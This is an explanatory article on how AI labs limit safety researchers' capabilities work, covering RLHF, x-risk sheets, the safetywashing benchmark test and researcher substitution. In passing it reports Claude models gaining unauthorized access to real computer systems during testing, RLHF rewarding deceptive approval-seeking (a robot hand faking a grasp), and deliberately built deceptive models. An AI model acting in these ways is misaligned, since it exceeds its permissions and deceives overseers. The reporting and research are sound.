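# Limits on capabilities work by safety researchers at AI labs

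## How safety work can advance dangerous capabilities

Limits on capabilities work are the rules, promises and contract terms by which AI companies and their staff try to keep safety researchers from making AI systems more powerful. Some are informal, as when a researcher decides not to help train the next model. Others are formal, such as a committee that can stop an experiment or a clause in an employment contract. They mainly concern frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models and employ many of the people who study how those models could do harm.

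Safety research is meant to reduce the harm AI systems may cause. It includes alignment, the effort to make a model pursue what its developers intend; interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model; and testing for dangerous capabilities. Safety staff also do a lot of ordinary engineering. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the work by the stage a model has reached. During research, staff keep the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Once colleagues begin using it inside the company, safety staff test its alignment and monitor its behaviour. After release, they try to block misuse.

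Capabilities work is research or engineering that makes AI systems better at tasks in general, whatever its motive. Much of it goes into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good results. A safety researcher who finds a better way to train models has done capabilities work, even if she only wanted to make the models more honest. A gain in general capability that results from safety work is called a capabilities externality.

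Safety and capabilities staff are hard to keep apart because they need the same things. Safety researchers study the lab's newest models, run their experiments on its computers with its training code, and answer to the same executives. Older models are enough for some of this work, but a safeguard that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist*, a plan for what the company would have to get right, that safety work there "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". He listed several things that could go wrong, including a shortage of computing power, a botched pretraining run and a missed shift in methods. On that view, safety researchers have a reason to want the capabilities team to succeed.

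### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could contribute to severe harm. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company is supposed to strengthen its protections. The most common concerns were help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, and the automation of AI research.

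OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical when it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must have them during development, even if it never plans a release.

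General and dangerous capabilities overlap heavily. A model that understands programs better will usually be better at finding flaws in them. The overlap is nearly complete for the automation of AI research, because the labs' own lists of dangerous capabilities include the ability to do a capabilities researcher's work.

### Four routes from safety to capability

**A safety method can make models more useful.** The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes several answers to the same request, and people pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This is useful for safety because developers can train for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as honesty or good judgement about when to refuse. But a model that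 does what people want is also a better product, and RLHF helped turn systems that only continued a text into assistants such as ChatGPT. Researchers still disagree about whether it did more for safety or for capability.

A newer case is less clear. In November 2026 OpenAI released a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as a large advance in skill and says it was trained to stay within the limits its users set. The company tested whether the model would leave alone some easy targets outside its assignment. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026), it did so in 99.93% of cases without any special safety instructions, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. These are OpenAI's own tests, and they provide no evidence that training for restraint made the model better at hacking. It is more likely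 that alignment work can spread a dangerous skill without increasing it, because a security firm will be more willing to give an agent access to a live network if the agent stays within its limits.

**Researchers make dangerous models to study them.** They may train a model to deceive, to learn whether ordinary safety training removes the deception. More often they take an existing model and switch off its protections, because they learn little about how well a model could attack a computer if it refuses to try. This testing also rewards skill at getting a model to perform at its best. Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared include a commitment to test a model at its full capability, and any tools or instructions that testers find to raise a model's score also make it more capable for anyone else who uses them.

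A model can also do damage while it is being tested. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Testers had deliberately run the models without their cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration in an outside contractor's test environment let the models reach the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported a similar incident with Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. These models are an imperfect example because nobody had built them to be dangerous, but the harm did come from safety testing. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

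Such a model can be dangerous even if the lab never releases it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that thieves may steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and that employees may secretly misuse the model. The model may also pursue goals its makers never intended. A company can withdraw a model from public use, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist.

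Results can leave a lab through papers, conference talks and conversations between friends at rival companies. The clearest recent case involves a report written to inform the public about risk, for which METR spent eleven weeks examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others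 to go faster".

McCandlish also gave commercial sensitivity as a reason for the redactions, and he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the hidden material would have helped a competitor, or how much Anthropic would have withheld anyway. The spread of research between companies can also be beneficial. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that other companies adopt safety techniques once they are published, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). However, training methods will spread to competitors in the same way.

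**A person moves to capabilities work.** Amodei's career is an example, though he would describe it differently. By his account, he took up work on AI's risks in 2016. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post from Tech Trenches, recalls that three years later he led the research team at OpenAI that built GPT-2, an early language model that the company at first held back as too dangerous to release in full. He then co-founded Anthropic, which competes to build the strongest models. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he argues that a careful company at the front makes the whole industry safer, and that Anthropic's record supports this. Someone may accept that argument and still count his move as a transfer of skill from safety to capabilities.

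Employees can switch between safety and capabilities work without leaving their company. By late 2026, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related projects, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) teams, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Earlier that year, about 150 product engineers had moved to security work, Fortune (2026) reported. These moves were a gain for safety, but they also suggest that many of the skills carry over, and an employer can also reassign people from safety to capabilities.

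### Why the question has sharpened

By late 2026 the labs were reporting that their models had reached, or were about to reach, the capability levels their policies warn about. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber its top cybersecurity rating, Critical, up from High for the previous version, and limited it to vetted customers (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In November it told prospective investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this finding on its expectations of future models and its overall rate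 of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The company does not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold, though it calls that assessment uncertain. A safety method that also made weak models somewhat more able mostly produced a better chatbot, but the same improvement now goes into systems that can break into well-defended networks and help build their successors.

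### The limits and what they address

Five kinds of limit recur in this field. A role limit is a rule on what a person may work on in a given job. A pledge is a researcher's private or public promise that no court enforces. A review board decides whether to approve, change or stop a research project based on the harm it could do. Under a need-to-know rule, staff may share a finding only with people whose work requires it. Contracts can also restrict employees after they leave, most directly through a noncompete, which bars them from working for a competitor for some time.

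| How safety work adds capability | Limits that address it | Who applies them | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety method makes models more useful | Role limits, pledges | The employer; the researcher | Gains that nobody foresaw when the work began |
| Researchers make a dangerous model to study it | Review boards | A committee, inside the lab or outside | Projects that nobody thinks to submit |
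| A finding spreads | Need-to-know rules | The employer | Use of the finding by the lab that made it |
| A person moves within the lab | Role limits, pledges | The employer; the researcher | A change of post that ends the role limit |
| A person moves to another lab | Noncompetes; pledges | The employer and the courts; the researcher | Moves after the term runs out |

Limits on safety researchers are least suited to controlling the spread of methods. A limit on roles can keep an alignment researcher off the pretraining team, but it does little to stop that team from later adopting an alignment technique. Secrecy may slow a lab's rivals, but it leaves the lab free to use everything its safety staff discover. This is one reason a company may find secrecy easier to accept than a rule on its own research.

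Some proposals combine several limits. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) found that governance of how AI companies use their own advanced systems internally "appears absent". They recommended that labs grant access to their strongest internal systems in tiers, according to need, and set up a board to oversee decisions about internal use, a wider task than reviewing single experiments. They drew on other industries where accidents can spread fast and be hard to reverse, particularly those handling biological agents and toxins.

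Anthropic has since begun to test a limit that applies to the model instead of the researcher. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that for 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration. He considers the delay small but worthwhile, partly as practice.

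Safety and security research is exempt from the 14-day wait, provided Anthropic has judged the model safe to use internally. During the wait, safety staff may work with the company's strongest model while their capabilities colleagues may not, so access depends on which projects count as safety. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides this for itself. Amodei's essay allows that an outside evaluator could judge it, but Tech Trenches found no commitment to have anyone check the 14 days or to log which jobs used the new model.

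## Telling safety research from capabilities research

Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety research, so someone at the company has to decide what qualifies. Role limits, pledges and review boards require the same decision, because each permits some work and forbids the rest. A researcher's motive does not settle the question, and a project's subject is not a much better guide, since a team can work on "truthfulness" for a year and improve only the model's factual knowledge.

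Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has helped develop two ways to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. The older is a questionnaire that researchers fill in about their own work, and the newer is a statistical test of benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models.

### The balance between safety and capability

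In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) describe two ways a researcher might improve a safety metric, such as how reliably a model notices an image unlike anything in its training data. She might improve that skill alone, or she might improve the model's general capabilities, which raises the metric too. The second approach has what they call a capabilities externality. They use "general capabilities" to mean such things as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision making in typical environments.

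A more intelligent model may have fewer accidents, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal. Intelligence also doesn't make people or machines honest or kind. So a researcher who has improved both safety and capability can't assume that the total risk has fallen.

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which they loosely call a safety-capabilities ratio because the two have no common unit. They argue that safety research should make models safer than the field's general progress would have made them anyway, and that more cautious researchers should aim for no gain in general capability. In practice, researchers need to measure both how much a method improves the safety metric and how much it changes the model's results on ordinary tests. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing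 unfamiliar inputs. Image classifiers get better at it as they get more accurate, but some methods improve it with little change in accuracy.

Work on truthfulness is harder to classify. A model can become more truthful by getting more facts right, by matching its confidence to how often it is right (calibration), or by stating only what it believes (honesty). The field already works on getting facts right, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

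They also answer an objection that safety staff at the labs would recognise, that some safety problems can only be studied in more capable models, so safety researchers must help build them. They reply that many neglected problems don't require more capable models, and that safety researchers can let others build the models and then study them. This suits a university better than a frontier lab, where the people building the models are colleagues who may be short of staff.

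### The form

To put the idea into practice, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote an "x-risk sheet" of 15 questions that authors can attach to a paper. X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. The first eight questions concern the long-term value of the work. Authors explain how it reduces existential risk, which hazards it addresses directly, and which wider factors it improves, such as safety culture or the cost of safeguards. They describe a future in which it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They also tick boxes if the findings are fragile, if no practical system could clearly beat humans at the task, if the method depends on human reliability, or if it greatly reduces capability or profit. A tick in the last box counts against the work, because companies under competitive pressure tend to skip safeguards that make their products worse.

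The next six questions deal with the balance.

| Question | What authors must consider | Reason for the question |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | How the work improves safety more than general capability | Authors can make their case, ideally by showing that there is no appreciable externality |
| 10 | A way in which the work could hasten general capabilities or existential risk | It makes authors look for the weaknesses of their own work |
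| 11 | Whether it advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study | A yes is some evidence of an externality, though not decisive |
| 12 | Whether it helps with general goals, including efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and following clear instructions | As for question 11 |
| 13 | Whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in humans | Such a skill may also rise with general ability in models |
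| 14 | Whether safety improves along with other capabilities, or because of them | A yes suggests a relatively large externality |

The last question leaves room for doubts and clarifications. There is no total score, and no single answer decides the matter.

An ideal safety method would neither reduce a model's capabilities nor increase them, which is hard to achieve. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to fool it, does well on the balance between safety and capabilities because it makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. That loss of accuracy is also why most image classifiers in practical use aren't trained this way, as Hendrycks and Mazeika admit in a sample form.

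### Two completed forms

"Representation Engineering", the 2023 paper that introduced the technique of that name, has a completed form in its appendix. The technique finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them to change the model's behaviour. Hendrycks and his co-authors answered question 9 by saying that they only nudge the behaviour of a fixed underlying model, so they were not improving general capabilities in any broad way. For question 10, they named only one danger, that people might worry less about deceptive AI and race harder.

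Other results in the same appendix cast doubt on those answers. Reading answers from a model's internal activity was more accurate than prompting it with worked examples on five standard question-answering tests. On one of them, average accuracy across three model sizes rose from 48.4% to 59.2%. Training a model for honesty also raised its accuracy on standard question sets. Even if the knowledge was already in the model, as the authors could fairly reply, drawing out more of it makes the model more useful, and an outside reviewer would probably have asked about that.

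Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) filled in the form much more candidly for *The Expertise Problem*. RLHF usually treats everyone who rates a model's outputs as equally reliable, even though some raters know more than others. Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four raters with different areas of expertise and used the raters' feedback to train small virtual agents. When the algorithm sent each comparison to the rater who knew most about it, the average reward rose from 396 to 756 on a pole-balancing task and from 259 to 890 on a walking task.

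Their answer to question 9 begins "We hope to increase the capabilities of RLHF". They argued that better feedback would help most with tasks whose goals are hard to specify, including alignment research, and so would narrow the gap between these and tasks that are easy to score, such as getting people to click on things. They pointed readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposite view. Under question 10, they wrote that better reward models (the models in RLHF that learn to predict human ratings) could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems and let more people train AI for antisocial purposes. They expected the work to do more good than harm, but were not sure.

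On the forms, a toy experiment with a balancing pole looks riskier than a general technique for steering language models. Much of the difference comes from how strictly the authors judged their own work. Even the form's inventors, Hendrycks and Mazeika, gave themselves the benefit of the doubt in a sample form for a project Hendrycks had led, a set of text games that test whether agents behave morally. They wrote that the project had modified a popular software library to run GPT-2 faster, and that this "contributes to general capabilities research". But they left the box for question 12 empty because other tools already gave similar speed-ups, which may well be a sound reason.

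A self-graded form is still useful as disclosure because it gives outsiders specific claims to check. A clean form would work badly as a lab's condition for approving projects, because authors would learn to leave the boxes empty.

### A test that does not rely on the authors

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to replace such judgements with measurement. "Safetywashing" is their word for passing off progress in capability as progress in safety. Their four-step test shows whether a safety benchmark mostly measures how capable a model is.

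1. Collect many models' scores on tests of general ability. For their main results they used 26 chat models and 12 tests, covering subjects from school maths to medical exams.
2. Put the tests on a common scale. For each test, subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation, so that a 0 means average.
3. Combine the tests into one capability score. A method called principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the 12 results along which the models differ most. A model's score is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂, where each z is a rescaled result and each w its weight. For chat models this one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the test results.
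4. Rank the same models by a safety benchmark, with the safest at the top, and compare this with their ranking by capability. The comparison uses Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the two orders are identical, −100% if they are exactly reversed, and near zero if they are unrelated.

The following example uses invented numbers, with five models and only two tests of ability.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Refusal test |
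|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 52 | −1.92 | 41 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 59 | −0.61 | 55 | 82 |
| C | 50 | 56 | −0.46 | 48 | 45 |
| D | 60 | 63 | 0.84 | 66 | 77 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 2.15 | 73 | 58 |

With two tests that rise together, both weights are 1/√2. Model A's rescaled results are −1.41 in maths and −1.30 in reading, so its capability score is (−1.41 − 1.30)/√2 = −1.92. Spearman's correlation for n models is 1 − 6 × S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's ranks in the two lists. The quiz puts the models in the same order as the capability score except that B and C change places, so S is 2 and the correlation is 90%. For the refusal test, S is 26 and the correlation is −30%. A company could expect a better score on the quiz, but not on the refusal test, just from building a bigger model.

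In the real data, tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, which is a reference point for a high correlation. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2% with general ability, so a model's rank for truthfulness added little information beyond its general ability. Resistance to one automated jailbreak, which adds a computed string of text to a harmful request, had a correlation of −28.4% with general ability. Around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability.

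The choice of formula alone can determine whether a benchmark tracks a safety property or general capabilities. Researchers often measure calibration by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true. Across chat models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another measure, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The two differ because the Brier score is the sum of the calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. In another invented example, one model always assigns 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while a second always assigns 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers, so it adds 0.09 to the first model's score and 0.24 to the second's. Lower is better,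 so the more accurate model gets the better Brier score.

### What a low correlation leaves open

A limit on researchers has to classify projects, but the test only classifies benchmarks. A correlation across 26 models shows whether more capable models tend to score better, not what a particular technique does to a particular model. A defence against jailbreaks could also make the model a better programmer, and the benchmark's low correlation would not show this. To detect this effect, a lab has to run the same model with and without the technique on both safety and general tests, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed in 2022.

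Some safety research also has no established benchmark to test. For this reason, Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and the search for hidden behaviours planted in a model. They did test a quiz about biology that could help a weapons maker, counting fewer right answers as safer, and found a correlation with capability of −87.5%. By their standard this benchmark is hard to use for safetywashing, because nobody could pass off a bigger model as an improvement on it. But a team that trained a model to be dangerous in order to study it would get no warning from the correlation test.

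Even a low correlation is hard to interpret, because the benchmark may measure a separate safety property or nothing very consistent. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same capability label ranked models in similar ways. Benchmarks labelled as tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often disagreed with others under the same label, and were sometimes negatively correlated with them. The paper does not attribute this to poor construction, since a word like "bias" may cover several different things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) raises a similar doubt about HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Ren and colleagues used for their jailbreak figures, and tests whether refusing harm is a single trait that HarmBench could measure. Most safety benchmarks also differ greatly from real use. *How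 Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of those it surveyed test only single exchanges with a model.

The result can also depend on which models are sampled. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a misalignment measure across 21 models. When 19 newer models were added, the correlation was −0.16. The new margin of error still included −0.45, so the real relationship may not have changed. Among models from the same company, the correlation was positive for some companies and negative for others, and averaged close to zero. Much of what looks like an effect of capability may therefore come from how each company trains its models.

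Other recent work supports the idea that safety can change separately from general ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concluded that safety training had reduced some weaknesses by much more than growth in general ability would predict. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily agents turn to dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. It measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers. These votes rank models by human preference, which RLHF trains them to satisfy. Ren and colleagues had instead treated the same leaderboard as a benchmark of alignment, and found that it had a 62.1% correlation with capability.

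### RLHF as a test case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as safety work. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, published the method in 2017 with colleagues there and at DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Shane Legg. Five years later, OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Human raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no RLHF. Judged by those preferences, RLHF had helped make up for a more than hundredfold difference in size, though OpenAI had also first trained the smaller model to imitate answers written by people.

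RLHF fails question 12 of the x-risk sheet outright, because the question's list includes both helpfulness and following clear instructions. Hendrycks and Mazeika had RLHF in mind when they wrote that learning users' preferences about summaries or code can amount to making a model smarter, since users like smarter models. They would rather have researchers teach models more lasting human values. The correlation test gives mixed results. Benchmarks of human preference correlate with capability, at 62.1% and 78.7%. But developers also use RLHF to train models to refuse harmful requests, and resistance to jailbreaks does not correlate with capability.

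Christiano defended his work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that in the simplest plausible plans for alignment, people evaluate what an AI does, perhaps with help from other AIs, and train it towards the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, and perhaps fail completely, because consequences are hard to judge and a treacherous system could do damage before anyone corrected it. He saw RLHF as a first version that would need a lot of improvement. He also thought it mattered little to AI companies' revenue, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He wanted people to stop treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, and did not claim that all RLHF research helps.

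One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found the remark about revenue baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, with an effect similar to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, and gave RLHF most of the credit. The commenter assumed that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which is too strong because OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on conversations written by people. Another commenter argues that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without the earlier safety work.

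The charge is still plausible in a weaker form. Safety researchers developed a method that made language models much easier to sell, and they did it sooner than someone else would have. No one knows how much sooner. The benefit to safety is also in dispute. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists reasons to think that the method teaches models to win approval even by deceiving people. OpenAI's 2017 blog post about the method described an example in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be holding the object.

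"RLHF research" is too broad a category to base a rule on. A researcher who studies how raters get fooled and one who makes reward models cheaper to train are both working on RLHF, but only the second is clearly improving the product. A pledge by the alignment researcher Leo Gao rules out improving RLHF.

### Better alignment and the risk of misuse

The form and the correlation test both check for gains in general capability. A safety method that produces no such gain might still increase the danger by giving people firmer control of a system that some of them will misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as future AI that outperforms humans at practically every kind of intellectual work.

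If such a system has goals that conflict with ours, it may take power from humanity. If it instead does what its controllers want, they gain enormous power over everyone else. Success at alignment therefore seems to replace one catastrophe with another. This argument applies to the techniques people actually use, not to the concept of alignment, since in principle an AI could be aligned with the interests of everyone it affects.

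One argument is that large-scale misuse requires a system that reliably carries out a plan, and alignment techniques help to make AI reliable. The techniques also work for almost any purpose. A developer who can train a model to be harmless can use the same method to train it to be harmful, and a small amount of further training can undo earlier safeguards. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a variant of RLHF in which a model gives the feedback, concedes that the method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". Representation engineering can make a model more honest or less honest. The paper's form declared no broad gain in capability, and even if that was right, the form did not reveal this risk. For now, only people with access to a model's internals can use the technique, so the risk comes mainly from developers, thieves and anyone who downloads an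 open model.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung allow for exceptions. Work on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to subvert it, can reduce misuse without making the system easier to redirect. A highly autonomous AGI with the goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed most of the time. Outside risk assessments and less racing between companies should reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment. They looked at only a few techniques and call the matter speculative, and their argument concerns systems more powerful than today's. A milder version of it already applies to current systems. OpenAI trained its hacking model to stay within its users' limits, which also made it a more dependable tool for whoever sets those limits.

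Methods for controlling AI can also help bad actors, which makes it harder to decide what a limit on safety researchers should forbid. A limit that covers only general capabilities permits these methods. Forbidding everything that could help a bad actor would rule out much of alignment research, including work that may be needed to prevent a takeover. Most limits in this field cover only general capabilities, which is probably right for a rule that people have to apply every day, but leaves misuse to other safeguards.

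### Whether the line can hold

Some people think that alignment and capability cannot be separated. Ren and colleagues lay out the argument before testing it. If an aligned AI is one that satisfies human preferences, and humans prefer competent help, then a perfectly aligned AI must be supremely competent. Robustness also overlaps with capability, because a self-driving car that copes with strange conditions is both safer and more capable. So does scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI that knows more than its supervisors, because developers will need the same superhuman feedback to keep improving their models.

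The usual distinction is between what a system can do and how easily people can direct it towards a goal, which some call "aimability". Ren and colleagues give little weight to verbal arguments like this, since people can argue equally well that all adversarial robustness is a safety problem or that it is all a capabilities problem. Robustness benchmarks differ in how closely they track capability. ANLI, an older set of deliberately tricky questions, had an 81.5% correlation with capability, while the correlations for jailbreak tests were all negative. These results suggest that at least some safety methods can be separated from capability, though they do not show that all can.

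A rule can also be useful without settling every case. A tool that finds hidden triggers in a neural network is very unlikely to make models smarter, while a cheaper way to pretrain a model plainly will. A lab can write its rule around clear cases like these and have someone other than the work's author decide the rest. The remaining cases include RLHF and scalable oversight, which are among the most valuable things a safety team can offer its employer. The line is least clear where the lab has the most to gain from interpreting the rule leniently, which is a good reason not to let its product teams decide these cases.

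What counts as safety research also changes over time. Ren and colleagues suspect that the ANLI benchmark measured something distinct from general ability in earlier models, though it no longer does. They recommend rechecking benchmarks whenever training methods change, and prioritizing problems that growth in general ability will not solve on its own. A researcher who joins a lab under a rule against capabilities work may therefore find that a project the rule first allowed counts as capabilities work a few years later.

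## Whether one researcher's restraint reduces the danger

Even a lab that could sort every project correctly would need a reason to keep its safety researchers away from capabilities work. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Some safety work advances dangerous capabilities.
2. Researchers and their employers tend to underrate how much it does.
3. A researcher who abstains from such work lowers the total advance.
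4. The safety work lost is worth less than the danger avoided.

Few people in the debate deny the first premise, though they disagree about RLHF. The other premises are more contentious. Researchers who judge their own work well don't need a rule, and a rule achieves little if someone else does the work that researchers decline. It does harm if the safety work it prevents would have outweighed the danger it avoids.

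### Judging one's own work

Leo Gao's pledge rules out capabilities work altogether. One critic proposed that researchers instead choose the projects that do the most good overall, counting any incidental gain in capabilities as a harm. A project that made models slightly stronger could then go ahead if it also made them much safer.

Supporters of the stricter rule don't trust the people who would make that estimate. Capabilities work often wins promotion and colleagues' respect more quickly, and frontier labs pay very well. Someone who took the job for good reasons may later find new reasons to stay. Her employer has a similar bias, since it sells the models that her work improves.

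A conscientious researcher might also make the opposite error and sacrifice a lot of safety to avoid a small gain in capability, because capability gains are easier to see. A test score goes up or a product sells, while the result of good safety work may be an accident that never happens. Defenders of strict limits point out that RLHF's contribution to safety was also easy to see, but one example isn't enough to establish which error is more common.

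Direct evidence is scarce, but a recent finding suggests that people inside a lab judge their own effect on its pace poorly. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the company's progress had only about doubled. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains don't speed up a whole company by the same amount. The polls were about AI tools, not externalities, and if the staff were wrong, they overestimated the speed-up. Even so, a limit that relies on each researcher's estimate of her own effect on the lab seems unreliable.

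A researcher's judgment is still biased under a strict rule, because promising to avoid capabilities work gives her a new motive to decide that her current project doesn't count.

### If someone else does the work

Suppose a safety researcher is about to spend a year on a training method that would raise her lab's models by ten points on a test of general ability. She declines, and a colleague does the work at 80% of her speed. After a year the models have gained eight points instead of ten. The colleague takes another three months to reach ten, so her restraint has only briefly delayed the full gain.

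If g is the gain a researcher would have made in a year and r is her substitute's speed as a share of hers, her restraint reduces that year's gain by g × (1 − r). When her skill is rare, r is small. If she would have gained ten points in a year and the best available substitute works at 20% of her speed, her restraint reduces the first year's gain by eight points, and the project takes five years instead of one.

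Some people think interpretability researchers may be hard to replace. A capabilities engineer usually works on whatever will improve the next model, whereas someone trying to understand how models work may find an idea that nobody else was looking for. If further progress depends on such ideas, an interpretability researcher's restraint matters more than an ordinary engineer's. This is speculative, but it suggests that a limit should focus less on routine engineering and more on unusual ideas.

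The effect also depends on where the substitute comes from. Suppose he leaves another capabilities project that would have added three points, and nobody takes it over. The lab then loses five points in total. If he comes from a safety team instead, the lab still loses only two points of capability, but it also loses his safety work.

Each researcher's restraint has a larger average effect when many abstain together, because the lab runs out of good substitutes. Suppose ten researchers each have a different ten-point project, and their lab can find only four substitutes. The best works at 80% of normal speed and the others at 60%, 40% and 20%. Once the lab has used all four, it has to drop any further projects that researchers decline.

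| Researchers who decline | Points gained in a year | Points removed | Points removed per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 94 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 8 |

A researcher who abstains alone removes only two points, so she may reasonably conclude that it isn't worth the trouble. If all ten abstain, they remove an average of eight points each. This is a good argument for public promises, because each researcher has more reason to abstain when she expects the others to. The argument is weaker at labs with many qualified applicants who could replace them, as frontier labs generally have. Rival companies can also do the work instead. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes Anthropic's call for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development, which would deal with this problem between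 companies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a case of replacement that involved computing power instead of people. On August 7, 2026, the company tightened security around Astra, then its newest model, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers meanwhile used more of it on other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, so total use hardly changed.

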